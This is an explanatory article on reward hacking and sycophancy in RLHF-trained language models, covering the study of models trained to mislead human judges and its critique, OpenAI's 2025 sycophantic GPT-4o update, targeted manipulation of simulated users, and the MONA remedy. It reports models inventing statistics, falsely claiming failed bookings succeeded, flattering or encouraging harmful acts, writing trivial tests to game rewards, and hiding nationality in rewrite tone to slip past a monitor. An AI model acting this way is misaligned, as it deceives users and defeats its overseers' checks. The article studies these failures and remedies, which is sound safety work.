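Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the judge approves 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so overall approval is 60%. If the share of right answers rises by one percentage point, overall approval rises by 0.4 points, because the two approval rates differ by 40 points. If wrong answers become more convincing and their approval rate rises by one point, overall approval rises by 0.5 points, because half the answers are wrong. The reward measures only approval, so training follows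 whichever change is easier to find.

Persuasion also weakens the incentive to be right. Once the judge accepts 70% of wrong answers, an extra point of accuracy adds only 0.1 points of approval.

### Over-optimising the reward model

Earning a high reward through behaviour the developers didn't want is called reward hacking. To limit it, RLHF normally includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, as the training of written explanations did. With a penalty of strength β, the best possible model gives each answer z a probability proportional to

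p₀(z) · e^(r(z)/β)

where p₀(z) is the answer's probability before training. A smaller β gives the reward model's scores more influence.

Suppose 90% of a model's answers are ordinary, with a quality of 5, and 9.9% are good, with a quality of 7. The last 0.1% have a quality of 2, but the reward model scores them 8. It scores all the others correctly.

| Penalty strength β | Average score from the reward model | Average true quality |
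|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 8.0 | 2.0 |

Light training helps because good answers are much more common than bad ones that fool the reward model. With a weaker penalty, the bad answers come to dominate, and quality collapses while the score keeps rising. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a study of one proposed remedy, cites work by Gao and colleagues that found this pattern in RLHF. As training optimized the learned reward more strongly, performance on a more trusted measure peaked and then fell.

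Under the same formula, a slight bias in the judges can produce a strong bias in the model. Suppose that in 60% of comparisons, judges choose a reply that agrees with the user's opinion over one that doesn't. The two replies' scores then differ by about 0.41. With β = 0.1, a model that agreed with users half the time before training will agree 98% of the time afterwards. This tendency to tell people what they want to hear is called sycophancy.

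*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces this path from biased comparisons through the reward model to the trained model. According to the paper, earlier evidence was mostly observational and often couldn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the optimisation. Its proposed correction stops agreement from rising during training and otherwise keeps the model as close as possible to the result of ordinary training. In the example, agreement would stay at 50%. The correction wouldn't remove sycophancy the model had before RLHF.

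### An experiment with judges short of time

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model more convincing to real people without making it more accurate. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. Both tasks have known right answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy and approval separately.

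The question-answering experiments used two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's ratings of answers accompanied by arguments. The general one was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people choose between two chatbots' replies.

For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule that imitated the judges. In a pilot, judges had mostly relied on a few simple tests, about 2.4 per program. The rule therefore gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest official tests. Its rewards correlated with the judges' decisions at 0.59, compared with 0.49 for a check that used every official test.

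After the model was trained, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. None of them knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
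|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three. The last column counts only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in accuracy can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, judges were wrong more than half the time after training.

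The trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotations. Its arguments were also more consistent than those of the untrained model, which sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, so judges relied more on running tests. One passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find. Judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

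Wen and colleagues then repeated the training but rewarded correctness itself, so a program, for example, had to pass every official test. Accuracy rose, and the models misled judges far less often when they were wrong. Judges of programs also became better calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. In question answering, the arguments became less convincing because the reward did not depend on them, and judges often said they were unsure.

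This comparison suggests that the problem comes from the reward and not from reinforcement learning itself. But a reward for correctness requires an answer key, and developers often rely on human judges because they don't have one.

### What the reward model couldn't read

The question-answering results have since come into doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found two serious problems:

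- During training, the code cut each passage off after about 480 tokens, although passages averaged about 5,000. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the questions were then impossible to answer.
- The reward model saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage.

The language model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so training could only make the argument more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

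They then gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. They attribute the original hacking entirely to the missing text, but another of their experiments doesn't support this. When they kept Llama 3.1 and cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it didn't fall as the reward rose. The newer model or the reasoning must also have made a difference.

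Chandna and colleagues tested only the general reward and didn't repeat the study with human judges. A model with 72% accuracy still gets 28% of the questions wrong, and its arguments for those answers could be more convincing than before training.

The programming results hold up better. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But the critics say in their post on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

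In a reply included in the post, the original researchers say that RLHF software commonly cuts off long texts, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. However, the judges in their experiment had the passage, though for only three minutes. The reward model had less information than the people it stood in for, so the experiment probably exaggerates what RLHF would do with a better surrogate.

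### The ChatGPT update that pleased its testers

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

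A small change in the weights on the reward signals can make training encourage flattery. Suppose a flattering reply scores −1 on the primary signal and +2 on user ratings, while a plain reply scores 0 on both. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering reply scores −0.4 and training discourages it. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores +0.2 and training encourages it.

None of the tests OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy, and an A/B test suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions. Those reactions included thumbs-up ratings, which training had also rewarded, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on the test too.

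The explanation is OpenAI's own early assessment. The company says each change had looked beneficial by itself, and it reports no results from training without the rating signal, so ratings may be only part of the cause. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That change would make credit assignment harder, because a user's satisfaction after several weeks depends on many replies and on much else in the user's life.

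### Finding the users who reward bad advice

Average ratings can also hide harm to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a safety-tuned chat model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Language models played the users. The conversations covered four situations:

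- Users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved of encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later if they had tried it. The model learned to leave out the risks.
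- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree, however extreme the opinion.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. At first all the simulated users rewarded it in their ratings, which is unrealistic, so the researchers repeated the first situation with a mixture of users. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice.

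Training on approval can reward harmful advice even when few users are susceptible to it. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and approve only of encouragement, while the rest approve only of honest advice. A model that gives everyone honest advice earns 98% approval, and one that encourages everyone earns 2%. A model that encourages only the susceptible users and is honest with the rest earns 100%. Developers would see average approval rise by two percentage points, although the model now gives harmful advice to everyone likely to act on it.

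This strategy requires the model to recognise susceptible users. In the experiment, the background text described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Real conversations may contain weaker clues. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated ratings don't represent real users in general, but consider them plausible for certain minorities. The study therefore shows that a model can learn to find and exploit such a minority, but it doesn't measure how large that minority is among real users.

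The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

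Carroll also co-wrote the critique of the RLHF experiment. In it, Carroll and colleagues accept that training on users' ratings can produce manipulation. Their doubts are about training on the judgements of paid annotators, who aren't asking for help with their own lives.

### Removing credit for changing the person

Better judges and better reward models still leave the system with an incentive to influence the person. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing that incentive. The paper defines delicate states as those that are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence, such as a person's political beliefs or tastes.

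Imagine a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. An online service recommends an article, and its reward is a click. One arrow runs directly from the recommendation to the click, because people click on articles that suit their tastes. Another runs from the recommendation to the person's tastes, and from there to later clicks. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the recommendation credit for its effects along both paths. A path-specific objective removes the arrow from the recommendation to the person's tastes, and counts only what remains:

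reward for action a = the result of taking a, with the delicate state as it would have been after a default action

Suppose someone clicks on science articles 60% of the time and on angry political articles 50% of the time, but each political article raises the chance of a click on the next one by 25 percentage points. Two science articles bring 1.2 clicks on average, and two political ones bring 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25, so ordinary training favors politics. An objective that holds the person's tastes at their starting point counts only 1.0 clicks for the two political articles, so training on it favors science. By design, this objective omits what work on performative prediction calls the adaptation term.

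Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the method with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. An agent trained as if the person always stayed put takes the long way. If the person falls into the river by accident, this agent will take the short way, because its training removes only the incentive to move the person.

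In a simulated recommendation service where users grow more interested in whatever they see, the method slowed but did not stop the drift in users' tastes, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, so an agent with no incentive to change people can still change them as a side effect.

The method is hard to apply to real people because developers have to estimate what a person would have been like after the default action. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt show that experiments can't generally identify this beyond a single step without further assumptions. In practice, developers would need another model of the person, which would have its own errors.

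The method is also a poor fit for RLHF. A click depends partly on the article itself, so some of the reward remains after the arrow to the person's tastes is removed. But a judge's approval depends entirely on what the judge comes to believe about the answer, so removing the path through those beliefs would remove the whole training signal.

### MONA: judging each step before its results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the judge's approval but remove credit for what happens later. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary agent chooses the action with the highest value of

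reward now + expected future rewards

A MONA agent chooses the action with the highest value of

reward now + overseer's approval

In MONA, an overseer (a person or a model) estimates how useful an action will be for the rest of the task. The estimate must not depend on what the action actually leads to. TAMER also used a one-step horizon, but MONA uses one to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up an undeserved reward later.

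Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It is rewarded for writing correct tests, however thorough they are, and for the share of those tests the program passes. Suppose correct tests earn 0.1 and the program earns up to 1. With thorough tests, the program passes 60% of them and the total is 0.7. With trivial tests, it passes all of them and the total is 1.1. Ordinary training gives the test-writing step credit for the extra 0.4, so the model learns to write trivial tests. With MONA, that step earns 0.1 whether the tests are thorough or trivial.

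The results followed this pattern in all ten runs of each method. The MONA model scored lower on the reward used in training but better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

In the second setting, a language model first rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, and then approves or rejects it using only the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way conveyed nationality through the tone of its rewrites, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality detected almost nothing. The MONA model did about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't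 affect its decisions.

The third setting is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. From the released results for agents that used neural networks, Heath reports the following rates:

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box as intended |
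|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. This doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because an action that earns approval now could still set up a reward hack by accident.

### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent learns only strategies whose value the overseer can foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a mistake wouldn't have approved it, so MONA would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best strategy if the overseer's foresight is perfect. If the overseer scores each action by the results an expert would expect to achieve after it,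 MONA does at least as well as the expert. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, in which developers could still detect and correct reward hacking.

Simulating what happens next is a risky way to improve the overseer's foresight. In the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the final decision and used the result as approval for the rewritten application. The model soon learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its rewrite again, because the frozen copy responded to it. *MONA three month later*, a follow-up by the same researchers, adds that the overseer shouldn't use any highly accurate predictor of the outcome, such as a prediction market.

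This rule conflicts with some methods for improving credit assignment. CollabLLM's simulated look-ahead, which rewards useful questions, also gives the assistant credit for any influence on the simulated user that raises the final score. OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction has the same weakness. Under MONA, an assistant would learn to ask a question only if the overseer could see in advance why it was worth asking.

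### When the overseer is wrong

MONA doesn't help if the overseer approves of a bad action. As the proof about incentives states explicitly, the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for example by making a bad plan sound good. Farquhar and colleagues say this is why MONA can't solve sycophancy. In the programming task, MONA also wouldn't stop the model from writing code that stores the expected output of each test, since that takes only one step. Developers therefore have to make the steps small enough for the overseer to judge each one accurately.

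RLHF usually rewards one reply at a time, so *MONA three month later* describes it as already similar to MONA. The persuasive arguments in the question-answering experiment and the flattery in ChatGPT both fit within a single reply, so MONA would not remove the incentive to produce them. Among the situations with simulated users, MONA could help most where a user tries something harmful and then gives better ratings. The reward there comes from later messages, so an overseer who disapproved of the original advice would remove the incentive to give it. MONA wouldn't help with users who immediately approve of encouragement if their ratings also served as the overseer's approval.

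Showing judges the consequences of an answer could make them harder to fool. Liang and colleagues reduced sycophancy by letting judges see simulated outcomes before rating a reply. Farquhar and colleagues discuss this work, but their method, MONA, excludes such information because using it can reward multi-step hacking. They prefer to have judges rely on foresight and to address errors within a single step in other ways, such as giving judges better tools.

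A person can't approve every step of a long training run, so a practical version of MONA would need a learned overseer. Heath tried one in the camera game. One simple classifier predicted how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour, another predicted how likely it was to lead to the hack, and the difference between the two predictions served as approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did what the designers intended in only 11.9% of games.

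These runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. An agent that rarely completes the task also has little opportunity to cheat. Heath says longer training could lead to either more intended behaviour or renewed hacking, since the learned overseer is itself a surrogate that an agent might exploit.
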